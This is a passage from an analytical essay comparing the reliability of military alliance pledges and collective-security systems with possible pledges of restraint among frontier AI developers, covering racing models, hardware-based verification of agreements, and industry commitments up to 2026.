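The 74.5 per cent figure is a poor guide to whether states will keep a defence pledge, because it also covers promises not to fight, which a state can keep by doing nothing. The 41 per cent figure is a better guide, but it combines two very different periods.

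### The fall after 1945

Storm lists Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's cases from 1945 to 2003, and only 6 of the 44 (about 14 per cent) count as honoured. Her totals imply that states kept about 60 per cent of their defence pledges before 1945.

Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, who put the overall rate at about two-thirds in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, also found that alliances were less reliable after 1945, particularly those with many members. They traced the low figure for large alliances to a small number of closely related cases. Storm's list contains a similar cluster. The Arab League appears seven times, from the Sinai war of 1956 to the Iraq War of 2003, and Storm counts it as having broken its promise each time. These failures are good evidence about the Arab League, but they do little to show whether others would keep their promises.

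Large alliances may also score badly because researchers can record a violation when only one member fails to act. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann recorded the pact between Australia, New Zealand and the United States as broken in the Korean War. Storm points out that a newer edition of the war data lists New Zealand as a participant, so the pact would count as kept. Counting a pledge as kept only if every member acts can be very misleading. In the earlier example of a five-member pledge that needs three members to act, if each acts 75 per cent of the time, the punishment works in 90 per cent of cases, but all five act in only 24 per cent.

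The United States does worst on this measure. Storm identifies five cases after 1945 in which it owed help, and Berkemeier and Fuhrmann recorded all five as violations. Two of them come from the 1969 war between El Salvador and Honduras. The United States had promised to defend both countries, so it could not have defended one without fighting the other.

In the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, another of the five, communist China fired almost 475,000 shells at the Taiwanese-held Kinmen islands between 23 August and 6 October. American forces did not join the battle, but they escorted Taiwan's supply boats. The United States also supplied heavy guns and the air-to-air missiles that helped Taiwan's pilots win, and Taiwan kept the islands.

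Storm argues that researchers should count such support. She is right about 1958, but almost any ally can point to some help it gave, so a loose enough standard would make every promise look kept. A challenger cares whether the help will be enough to stop its attack. In 1971, for example, the United States sent an aircraft carrier towards the Bay of Bengal during Pakistan's war with India, and Pakistan still lost its eastern half.

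### Pledges that never face a test

Wars test only some alliances. By Storm's count, 53 per cent of the defence alliances active between 1816 and 1944 faced a war that triggered their obligations, compared with 19 per cent of those active from 1945 to 2003. NATO's mutual-defence promise is not among Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's American cases because they counted only wars between states, and NATO members have invoked the promise only once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

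Smith argues that challengers pick on alliances they expect to fail, which suggests that the tested alliances are less reliable than the rest. But counts of promises kept in wartime also miss some of the least reliable alliances. Johnson and Wolford (2022), in *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation*, found that disputes with unreliable alliances were the least likely to escalate. In their model, members who doubt that help will come make concessions rather than risk a war. Czechoslovakia had a treaty with France in 1938, but it surrendered the Sudetenland without fighting, under French and British pressure, so a wartime count leaves that case out.

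The wartime record can make alliances look more or less reliable than they are. Suppose that half of 100 alliances would keep their promises 90 per cent of the time and the other half 20 per cent, for a true average of 55 per cent. Challengers confront 5 of the reliable alliances and 25 of the unreliable ones. If every confrontation led to war, researchers would see allies keep their word in 32 per cent of cases. If 20 of the unreliable alliances gave in without a war, the figure would be 55 per cent, matching the true average only by coincidence.

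In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), Leeds argued that alliances should usually be fairly reliable. She found that states were more likely to break their promises when their power or their way of making policy had changed since they signed. Major powers and non-democracies also broke their promises more often, which Leeds attributed to their losing less by doing so. The finding about major powers is bad news for small states, which mostly rely on a major power to defend them.

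### Promises written to be kept

States that expect to suffer for breaking a promise have a reason to be careful about what they promise. In *Careful Commitments*, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2015) argued that this applies most to democracies, where voters can easily remove a leader who has damaged the country's reputation. They examined 536 alliances formed between 1815 and 2003, about a third of which required members only to consult one another in a crisis.

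Britain and France made such an agreement in 1912. Their military staffs planned joint operations, but either government could stay out without breaking its word. Britain joined France in August 1914, but only after days of cabinet argument and a German invasion of Belgium.

Chiba and colleagues estimated that an alliance had a 20 per cent chance of requiring only consultation if none of its members was a democracy, 35 per cent if half were and 55 per cent if all were. These estimates allow for the members' shared interests, the threat they faced and other differences. The result held when the researchers left out NATO, American alliances or the whole Cold War.

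Drafters can also limit when a promise to fight applies. Of the 260 defence pacts in the data, 45 per cent named a particular enemy, place or other condition. In the Southeast Asia treaty of 1954, the United States restricted its duty to fight to cases of "communist aggression", so the treaty did not oblige it to help Pakistan against India. Pacts among democracies were more likely to contain such limits, although this pattern is less secure. The researchers found no clear difference between pacts whose members were all democracies and pacts where only half were.

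These choices help explain why scholars have disagreed about whether democracies are reliable allies. Leeds, who counted only wars that met a treaty's conditions, found that democracies kept their promises more often. Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch reached the opposite conclusion in 2004 by checking whether members of a defence pact joined any war their allies fought. Democracies limit their promises more than others do, so this test counts more of their permitted absences as failures. Nieman and Gibler instead attribute democracies' good record to their tendency to be in peaceful regions, where nobody calls on their promises.

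A partner may prefer a broad promise that an ally sometimes breaks to a narrow one that it nearly always keeps. Suppose one ally promises help against any attack and comes 60 per cent of the time. Another promises help against only half the likely attacks, comes 90 per cent of the time when the promise applies, and never comes otherwise. The second ally keeps its word more reliably, but its partner can expect help in only 45 per cent of attacks.

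### What collective security asks of its members

Members of a collective-security system can't easily narrow their promise in this way, because it has to cover every member. In 1991 Charles and Clifford Kupchan set out the conditions under which states might keep such a broad promise. The other states together must be able to overwhelm any single state. The major powers must broadly agree on the kind of international order they want to protect, and they need some sense of belonging to the same community.

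In *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994/95), Mearsheimer complained that supporters of collective security never explain how frightened states come to trust each other, when a state that trusts the wrong partner may not survive. He also raised the practical objections that it may be unclear who started a war, and that members hesitate to punish old friends, leave the fighting to others and take too long to assemble a coalition. Governments, especially democratic ones, also dislike letting an organisation decide when they go to war, he argued.

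The Kupchans replied in *The Promise of Collective Security* (1995) that Mearsheimer had attacked only the most demanding version of collective security. A small group of major powers can agree to consult and act together without an automatic duty to fight, as Europe's great powers did after 1815. The Kupchans also argued that collective security is worth trying even if it sometimes fails, because an aggressor faces overwhelming force when it works instead of a roughly equal opponent, and the states willing to fight can still form an ordinary alliance if it fails, leaving them no worse off than before.

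This last argument holds only if the members have kept up their own defences. A state that disarmed because it trusted the others would be worse off if they did not come to its aid. Members may also lose a useful partner by punishing a defector, as Britain and France feared when Italy attacked Abyssinia.

### Four cases

The two sides of this debate argue over the League of Nations and its successor, the United Nations. The table compares four invasions that tested these organisations.

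| | Manchuria, 1931 | Abyssinia, 1935–36 | Korea, 1950 | Kuwait, 1990–91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did members identify the aggressor? | Only after 17 months | Yes, within days | Yes, the same day | Yes, the same day |
| Did the strongest members expect to lose by acting? | Yes, they feared a war with Japan | Yes, they wanted Italy's help against Germany | Yes, but they expected to lose more by standing aside | Yes, but they expected to lose more by standing aside |
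| How fast was the response? | No sanctions or force | Partial sanctions after six weeks | American air and naval support in two days | Sanctions in four days, war after five and a half months |
| What happened to the victim? | China lost Manchuria | Italy conquered it | South Korea survived | Kuwait regained its independence |

In September 1931 Japanese officers blew up a section of a Japanese-run railway in Manchuria, blamed Chinese soldiers and used the explosion as an excuse to seize the region. Japan had a treaty right to keep troops along the line, so other governments could treat the fighting as a local clash. The League sent a commission to investigate, but it did not reach Manchuria until the following April, after Japan had set up a puppet state. The League's Assembly rejected Japan's case in February 1933, and Japan left the organisation. Neither Britain, which was in a financial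 crisis, nor the United States, which had never joined the League, wanted to fight Japan over Manchuria.

Italy invaded Abyssinia on 3 October 1935, and four days later the League's Council found that Italy had gone to war in breach of the League's rules, so members could not claim that the breach was unclear. They stopped lending to Italy, selling it arms and buying its goods, but they did not cut off its oil, and Britain left the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships. France wanted Mussolini's support against Hitler, and Britain did not want to lose ships that it might need against Germany or Japan.

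Hitler's interpreter recalled Mussolini saying that an oil embargo would have forced him out of Abyssinia within a week. Mussolini may have been exaggerating, and American companies, whose government was outside the League, might have sold him the oil anyway. Without an embargo, Britain and France angered Italy but did not stop it, and by the end of 1936 Mussolini had moved towards Germany.

The response to North Korea's invasion of the South in June 1950 was much faster. The Soviet Union was boycotting the Security Council and so could not veto its resolutions. But President Truman announced American air and naval support hours before the Council recommended that members help South Korea. He feared that standing aside would encourage further communist attacks. Fifteen other countries sent combat units, though the United States supplied most of the foreign troops. Neither Korea belonged to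 the United Nations, so members were not punishing one of their own.

Iraq and Kuwait were both UN members, so the response to Iraq's 1990 invasion is the closest of the four to what supporters of collective security intended. The Security Council condemned Iraq on the day of the invasion and banned nearly all trade with it four days later. The Soviet Union, long a major supplier of Iraq's weapons, voted with the United States. American leaders also had their own interests at stake, since Iraq now threatened Saudi Arabia and its oil. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Japan, Germany and others paid most of the American costs of the war, so states that sent few soldiers or none still contributed.

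Mearsheimer's worry about identifying the aggressor fits Manchuria but not Abyssinia, where the League named Italy the aggressor in four days and Italy still won. The strongest members' interests explain the outcomes better. Four cases are too few to settle the question, especially since the United States was outside the League in both failures and led both successes, but they fit the view that members act out of interest better than the view that they act out of a shared identity. The 1990 case also gives the Kupchans some support, because the UN made it easier for states with an interest in acting to recruit others and share the costs.

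In all four cases the pledge had already failed to deter. Five months before the Korean War, the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, publicly described a line of defence in the Pacific that left out South Korea. A week before Iraq invaded Kuwait, the American ambassador told Saddam Hussein that her government took no position on the two countries' border dispute. North Korea and Iraq may both have concluded that no strong country would defend the country they invaded. The American response helped the victims but came too late to change the decisions to invade.

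### Buck-passing and chain-ganging

Allies can fail one another by doing too little or too much. Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder compared the two failures in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (1990). A state passes the buck when it leaves others to stop an aggressor, as Britain, France and the Soviet Union each tried to do in the 1930s. States form a chain gang when each feels so dependent on its ally that it follows the ally into war, as chained prisoners are pulled down when one falls. In 1914, for example, Germany backed Austria-Hungary against Serbia, Russia came to Serbia's aid, and France stood by Russia.

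Christensen and Snyder argued that how soon states help an ally depends on what their leaders believe about war. If leaders expect the attacker to win quickly, they join at once because they can't risk letting the ally fall. If they expect defenders to hold out, they can wait while others wear the attacker down.

Suppose an ally would lose 20 points by joining immediately but would then be safe. If it waits, it loses 100 points if the attacker wins and nothing otherwise. It should wait if it thinks the attacker has less than a 20 per cent chance of winning if the ally stays out, and join if it thinks the chance is higher.

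Leaders badly misjudged whether attack or defence had the advantage before both wars. Many expected a short war in 1914 and got years of trench fighting. In the 1930s the British and French remembered the trenches and expected defenders to hold, but Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940. The theory fits these two wars well, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because Christensen and Snyder developed the theory largely to explain them.

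Allies can also hold one another back. Leeds noted in Good Authority that an ally can refuse to support a partner that makes unreasonable demands, yet still promise to help if the other side makes them. An article in War on the Rocks argues that allies give American leaders a second opinion before an intervention abroad, and political cover if those leaders decide against it.

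## Does the reasoning carry over to a race between AI developers?

The governments that rescued South Korea and Kuwait had their own interests at stake, and it was clear which country had been attacked. When a frontier developer breaks a restraint that the others observe, it may be much harder to say whom it has attacked.

### What counts as an attack

Suppose several developers agree not to train models beyond a certain size until they know how to make them safe, and one goes ahead anyway. The table compares this breach with an invasion.

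| | Invasion | Breach of a restraint on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Troops cross a border | A developer trains or releases a model of a kind that the others are holding back |
| Victim | The invaded state | Everyone the model endangers, including the defector; rivals also lose customers |
| Defender | A state that helps the victim | A developer that acts against the defector at its own expense |
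| Punishment | Sanctions or war | Withdrawing something the defector needs, or resuming training to catch up |

An invaded government calls for help and names its attacker, whereas a dangerous AI model puts nearly everyone at some risk, so there is no obvious single victim to raise the alarm. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, pointed out that the harm from AI often falls on people who are neither developers nor customers, including future generations. A drug company that hurts its patients can expect lawsuits and trouble with regulators, but an AI disaster might do more damage than any company or insurer could pay for. Rivals notice when they lose business to the defector, but customers who switch to its better model are unlikely to think anyone has been attacked.

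Free-riding is therefore a severe problem. Suppose a breach would do the world 1,000 points of harm on average, and each of the four other developers would bear 5 of those points. If one of them could stop the breach by giving up 8 points, it would do nothing, although acting would save the world 1,000. The defector also neglects most of the harm. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing developers. Each bears only its own share of the danger that its haste creates for all three, and the calculation leaves out the public's losses.

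A developer that causes a catastrophe may be among its victims, unlike an invader that bombs another country's cities. This shared harm helps a pledge, because even a selfish developer has some reason to hold back if it believes in the danger.

If one developer breaks a conditional pledge of restraint, the usual penalty is that the others may resume too. This works badly for AI because renewed training brings back the danger that the pledge was meant to prevent, and the public bears it along with the defector. Developers would also need to agree on what counts as a breach. Askell and her colleagues noted that caution comes in degrees and that a company may fall short without intending to. A breach of a limit on the computing power used in training would be easier to recognise than a breach of a promise to be responsible, much as crossing a border is easier to recognise than intruding on a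 sphere of influence.

### The case for racing

In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition urging the American government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. The signatories acknowledged that competitive pressure kept any one company from slowing down alone. Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma, but people who would gladly slow down if everyone else slowed down too have the preferences of a Stag Hunt player. Their employers, which stand to profit from getting ahead, may not share them.

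The best argument for carrying on is that a careful developer that stops may hand the lead to a careless one, and this argument holds even if racing brings no profit. Suppose the careless developer has a 40 per cent chance of causing a disaster if it leads unopposed. If the careful one races, both have to hurry, and the risk becomes 20 per cent if the careful developer wins and 50 per cent if the careless one does. If each is equally likely to win, the overall risk is 35 per cent. Racing makes the careless developer more dangerous, but the overall risk is still slightly lower than if the careful one stops. However, any developer can use this argument, including a careless one, because few developers think of themselves as careless.

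*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the assumptions behind the argument for racing, which advocates usually apply to states. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. Advocates assume that someone could build it soon, that whoever controls it first will be able to dominate their rivals, that a nation's security depends on who controls it first, and that some rival is racing or soon will be. Many add that the benefits of AGI are worth having early, and that safety researchers need advanced systems to study. Some expect AI to speed up AI research so much that a short lead becomes a long one.

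### The replies

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept most of these assumptions at first and argue that racing is still a mistake. Even a winner that could make its AI do as intended would face other dangers, such as a rival starting a war to avoid defeat, or people gradually handing control of society to machines. Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next replaces it. Tests for dangerous abilities are also of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a model fails them.

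They illustrate the argument by changing the scores in a two-player game, but warn that only the order of the scores matters. The table shows what one player receives at each stage.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing is more dangerous than advocates think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
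| The winner may gain less than advocates think | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings further benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first two rows are Prisoner's Dilemmas. In the third, racing scores no better than restraint against a rival that holds back, but it never scores worse. Only the last row is a Stag Hunt, in which a player should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will do the same is more than one in three. The score of 5 in that row assumes that cooperation and deterrence reduce the dangers, so the conclusion depends on already having something like a working pledge.

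Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also reply that a rival's behaviour is not fixed. In the earlier example, suppose that the risk falls to 5 per cent if both developers stop. The careful developer then makes the world safer by stopping if this gives its rival more than a one-in-seven chance of stopping too. They take no position on what to do if a rival is certain to race whatever happens, the case that worries advocates most. They thought such certainty unrealistic, and argued in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way, partly because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved freely between companies and countries. The 2026 petition suggests that, a year later, the companies at least felt they were in a race.

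### A model of cutting corners

The idea that competition makes developers less careful has had a formal model since Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which appeared in a journal in 2016. It works as follows:

1. Each of *n* teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
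3. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, so precautions slow a team down.
4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.
5. A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The number *e* measures enmity: at 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

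Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ* on average. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut raises the chance of disaster by *ε*, an average loss of *ε*/*n*. The teams stop lowering their safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, they stay at complete safety.

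The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with *μ* set to 1.

| What the teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them both raise the chance of disaster, as one would expect. Surprisingly, disaster is also more likely when teams know their own and their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has to take risks to win, and a leader that can see a rival close behind takes fewer precautions.

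Knowing how strong a rival is may tempt a team to cut corners, but this doesn't necessarily undermine a pledge that relies on members watching one another. The teams in the model choose once, cannot make agreements and cannot respond to what they see. Members of a pledge who learn that a rival has broken its promise can respond.

### What later models add

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of what is safe, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, they race. If it is intermediate, they may race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects the other to do. If it is high, only keeping pace is stable. Faster safety research and more patient firms make restraint easier.

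Suppose two AI firms' profits would grow at 20 per cent a year if both raced, safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, and racing carries a constant yearly risk of disaster. If they start at the safety limit, they do better by both keeping to it only if that risk is above about 10 per cent. Even then, racing can remain stable, because a firm that slows down alone falls behind.

Fudenberg and Koh also studied what happens when a firm's progress stays hidden until it releases a product. A longer delay lets the firm build a larger lead before its rival reacts and makes breaking away more tempting. Openness therefore helps in their model, unlike in that of Armstrong and colleagues.

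A game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has a similar pattern. Two developers that always play safe can expect 59 points each, while an unsafe developer facing a safe one can expect about 122 if it avoids disaster. When these are the only strategies, both developers play unsafe if the risk of disaster is below about 52 per cent, and both play safe if it is above 92 per cent. Between those thresholds, each does best by matching the other. The payoffs are invented, but the game shows how a developer can knowingly run an enormous risk for a large enough prize.

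*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result. In its model of a race, the shared catastrophe cancels out of the conditions that determine when the actors move, so they race despite the risk. This makes sense if each expects someone to build the system anyway. A developer that faces the same disaster whether it wins or loses has no reason to let a rival win, and fear of catastrophe would restrain it only if holding back made the catastrophe less likely.

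Gan used a model to estimate how much the competition for first place matters. In the baseline, three racing developers take 18 months to go from AI that automates software engineering for AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule on research they take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 4 per cent. If only one developer adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only partly. Gan took the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the competition so that the model would produce the assumed racing speed. The results therefore show what follows from that scenario and are not a forecast.

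### What favours cooperation

Askell and colleagues asked what would make a developer more willing to cooperate. Let *p* here be the chance it gives to its rival's cooperating. It receives *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects alone and *d* if both defect. It should cooperate when

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*.

Developers have more reason to cooperate when they trust each other more (a higher *p*), the shared benefit is larger (a higher *a*), a rival's defection would hurt them less (a higher *b*), they would gain less by defecting alone (a lower *c*), or the outcome when everyone defects is worse (a lower *d*).

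A pledge can affect several of these at once. With the scores from the case for racing, where *a* is 3, *b* is 0, *c* is 4 and *d* is 2, a developer should not cooperate however much it trusts its rival. A punishment that takes 3 points from a lone defector lowers *c* to 1, and the developer should then cooperate if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do so. If the members also promise 1 point of compensation to a developer that cooperates alone, *b* rises to 1 and the threshold falls to about 33 per cent.

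Askell and colleagues wanted companies to cooperate on precautions while still competing in research. Gan's results suggest this may not be enough. When every developer in the model has to devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety research instead of 5 per cent, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to about 54 per cent, because the developers are still rushing. By 2026 the petitioners at the leading companies were asking for limits on the speed of development itself.

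### When the prize dwarfs the penalty

A pledge deters when the chance of punishment exceeds *B*/(*B* + *C*). In the earlier example, with a gain *B* of 10 points and a loss *C* of 30, that threshold was 25%. Suppose that getting ahead in AI is worth 1,000 points, perhaps because the lead would be permanent, while the loss stays at 30. The threshold rises to 1,000/1,030, or about 97%.

With the larger prize, each member of a five-member pledge that needs three members to act must be about 85 per cent likely to act, compared with 36 per cent when the prize was 10. Members that each act 75 per cent of the time comfortably deterred the defector at the smaller prize, but at the larger one the defector gains about 77 points on average by defecting. Even the highest count of alliance promises kept in wartime, 74.5 per cent, is below the 85 per cent this pledge needs.

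The calculation also favours the pledge more than it appears to. Because *C* is the defector's overall loss, a value of 30 means that the punishment takes away the whole prize and 30 points more. A 30-point penalty that left the prize alone would still leave the defector 970 points ahead, so the pledge would fail even if punishment were certain. When the prize is very large, members therefore have to stop the defector from getting it, not just penalise defection.

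### Time to respond

A pledge fails if detecting a breach and responding to it takes longer than the defector needs to get too far ahead to be stopped. Suppose the defector needs nine months. If the others take four months to notice the breach, two to agree on a response and six to make it effective, they are three months too late, however determined they are.

A delay also makes the required reliability harder to reach. If members are certain to act, a 90 per cent chance of acting in time gives a 90 per cent chance of effective punishment, which is more than enough to deter a defector when the prize is 10 points but too little when it is 1,000.

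Members of a pledge may have the least time to act when they need it most. On Gan's 18-month path, developers take about 15 months to cover the first half of the distance and only about 3 to cover the second, because each generation of AI speeds up research on the next. Three-quarters of the danger falls in those last 3 months. The coalition that freed Kuwait took five and a half months to go to war. Developers acting on a pledge at the same speed would have to start well before the halfway point, when the danger was still hard to see.

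### Which agreement gives the smallest head start?

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, examined how an agreement's design affects a defector's lead. They proposed adding a secure processor to AI chips and described two ways states could use it. Under a verification agreement, the processor proves what its chip has been doing, and anyone who sees a breach can respond. Under a built-in ruleset, the chip blocks forbidden work, such as training a model above a set size without safety checks.

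Aarne and Petrie expect verification to be more stable than a ruleset in most cases, although the ruleset sounds safer. If one side breaks a verification agreement, the other can abandon it immediately, because nothing restricts what it can run on its own chips. If one side secretly finds a way around a ruleset, its rivals remain bound until they can disable the restrictions on their own chips, so the defector keeps its head start for longer.

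They compared the value of defecting with the value of keeping the agreement, which they set at 1. Let *W* be the value of winning the race, *d* the chance that the race ends in disaster, and *h* the chance that the first to defect goes on to win if there is no disaster. Defecting is worth less than keeping the agreement when *W* × (1 − *d*) × *h* is below 1. If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of disaster is 10 per cent, the agreement is stable while *h* is below 0.74. Suppose that verification holds *h* to 0.55 and a ruleset lets it rise to 0.8. Defecting is then worth 0.74 under verification and 1.08 under the ruleset, so only the agreement with verification is stable.

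These results depend heavily on the prize being modest. Even if defection is detected instantly, two equal rivals each have an even chance of winning the race that follows. With a 10 per cent risk of disaster, the agreement therefore fails once the value of winning, *W*, is above about 2.2. If *W* were 10, the risk of disaster would have to exceed 80 per cent to prevent defection. Aarne and Petrie also treat losing the race as equally bad as a disaster, but they concede that most states would rather lose to human rivals than be destroyed, which makes racing more tempting than their figures imply.

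A ruleset would be better than verification if a brief breach could bring a decisive advantage, since verification would reveal the breach too late. With nearly continuous monitoring, a defector might have only hours before being detected, and Aarne and Petrie thought in 2025 that gaining a decisive advantage that quickly was not plausible at the time. When verification breaks down, it also leaves everyone with large numbers of unrestricted chips ready for the race that follows. Having those chips available may discourage defection, but it makes any defection that does occur more dangerous.

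### Three premises in dispute

Much of the pessimism about pledges depends on the belief that the winner takes everything. Askell and colleagues treated this as an open question. AI development might be a continuing contest with no finishing line, and latecomers often benefit from copying the leader's research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a developer with an advantage over today's systems may not have one over a rival only slightly behind. A developer at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. If the prize were worth 100 points instead of 1,000, each of the pledge's five members would need to be only about 65 per cent likely to act.

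Whether others can detect a forbidden training run is also disputed. The most advanced models have needed very large groups of chips, which are relatively easy to monitor, but more efficient methods could let a defector use fewer chips or spread them over several places. Seeing a data centre also does not reveal what its chips are training. Aarne and Petrie discuss a government that hides chips by claiming to have lost them, and suggest making chips that stop working unless their licence is regularly renewed. They also propose testing a random one in every thousand chips during production. If someone had tampered with a batch of 1,000, inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one of them. That would help, but a determined cheat would still have a reasonable chance of success.

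Nobody knows how large a lead a defector could build. If it advanced one level a month while the others stood still, it would need 15 months to get from level 15 to level 30, and a response within six months would leave it at most six levels ahead. Rivals can also steal the defector's model or train their own on its answers, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubted in 2025 that AI companies would soon be able to keep out the most capable government spies. Axios reported in July 2026 that Chinese models that anyone can download were closing the gap with American ones. But AI that greatly speeds up AI research could widen a small lead before rivals had time to copy the defector's model.

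A small gap between developers makes it harder for a defector to pull far ahead, but it also makes defection more tempting, because a little extra speed may be enough to take first place. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models a race between two states, distinguishes a leader, which may be able to pause from a position of strength, from a laggard tempted to cut corners to catch up. The laggard gives up more in a pause that preserves the current order, so a pledge may have to offer it something in return. Aarne and Petrie suggested that when one side is so far ahead that it expects to win anyway, the laggard might instead have to make concessions to get the leader to join.

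## What AI developers have pledged to one another, and what followed

By December 2026 the leading AI developers had made several promises to one another, or in public with one another in mind. None was a collective-security pledge, because none obliged anyone to act against a developer that broke its promise. The developers came closest to common defence in a dispute with the United States government, but even then OpenAI announced a contract of its own on the day the government punished Anthropic.

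| Date | Pledge | Trigger | What members must do | Penalty for a breach | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | OpenAI's charter | A careful rival comes close to building AGI first | OpenAI stops competing and assists the rival | None | OpenAI went on competing |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments, by 16 companies | A company cannot reduce a model's risks enough | Hold back that model | None | Companies wrote safety policies, some with exceptions |
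| April 2026 | Information-sharing through the Frontier Model Forum | Someone tries to copy a member's model | Share what they know | None | Sharing began |
| September 2026 | Embedded evaluators, at Anthropic and OpenAI | None; it applies all the time | Give outside evaluators the access an employee has | None | Evaluators started work, reportedly with less access than promised |
| 29 September 2026 | White House accord, by six companies | None; it applies all the time | Set up controls, audits and board oversight | None | The companies agreed target dates on 3 December |

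### Promises to help a rival

OpenAI made the most generous of these promises in its charter. It pledged to stop competing with, and start assisting, any careful project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. It suggested that a typical trigger would be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

Such a promise could remove the most dangerous part of a race. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams skimp on safety only to beat one another, so if one of two teams withdraws, the other has no reason to take risks. A frightened developer might also slow down if it knew its nearest rival would join it rather than overtake it.

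But the promise covers only a leader that OpenAI itself judges to be careful, and a company that wants to keep competing can nearly always find something careless about the company in front. If the leader really is careless, the charter does not commit OpenAI to do anything about it.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, deals with a narrower danger. Its members share information about attempts to copy a member's model by training another model on its answers. Suppose a copier needs 100,000 answers, and each company would notice anyone who took 50,000. The copier can take 35,000 from each of three companies without alerting any of them, but they may catch it if they compare their records.

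This promise looks more like a collective-defence pact than any other in the table, because members help one another against an outsider. But helping takes little effort, and each member has a selfish reason to do it, since the copier may target that member next. Each company also still decides for itself whether to close a suspected copier's accounts after a warning is shared.

### The Pentagon dispute

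In February 2026 Anthropic came under a kind of attack that other AI developers could have helped it resist. Its model Claude was the first that the American military had built into its most sensitive work. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight.

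Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" if it did not give way, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. The label, which the government had normally kept for companies it connected with foreign adversaries, would also push military contractors to drop Claude. According to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*, defence officials said they did not intend to conduct mass surveillance or rush autonomous weapons into use. They objected to a private company dictating how the government could use AI for national security.

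To carry out the threat without much harm to itself, the Pentagon needed another supplier. Elon Musk's company xAI had already accepted its terms, but Axios reported that few regarded xAI's Grok as a full replacement for Claude. That left OpenAI and Google, and the Pentagon was negotiating with both. Suppose that losing Claude would set the Pentagon back 10 points without a good substitute and 2 points with one, and that making an example of Anthropic was worth 5 points. The Pentagon would then punish Anthropic only if it expected OpenAI or Google to provide that substitute.

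Some Google and OpenAI employees saw the danger and, in an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided", asked their leaders to stand together and keep refusing the Pentagon's demands. By the evening of Thursday 26 February, more than 160 people at Google and more than 40 at OpenAI had signed, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*. Engadget soon counted over 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google. The signatories made up about one in 500 employees of Google's parent company and at least one in 200 at OpenAI. Roughly half kept their names off the public list.

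The signatories argued that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in. They wrote that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand."

Whether they were right depends on what the companies wanted. Suppose OpenAI would gain 4 points by signing on the Pentagon's terms. If it and Google both refused, the Pentagon would accept everyone's limits, which OpenAI values at 5 points. If OpenAI refused and Google signed, OpenAI would get nothing. OpenAI should then refuse if it thinks Google is more than 80 per cent likely to refuse too, and a clear statement from Google that it would refuse could be enough to persuade it. But if a joint refusal were worth only 3 points to OpenAI, it would sign even if it were certain that Google would refuse. The letter could help only in the first case.

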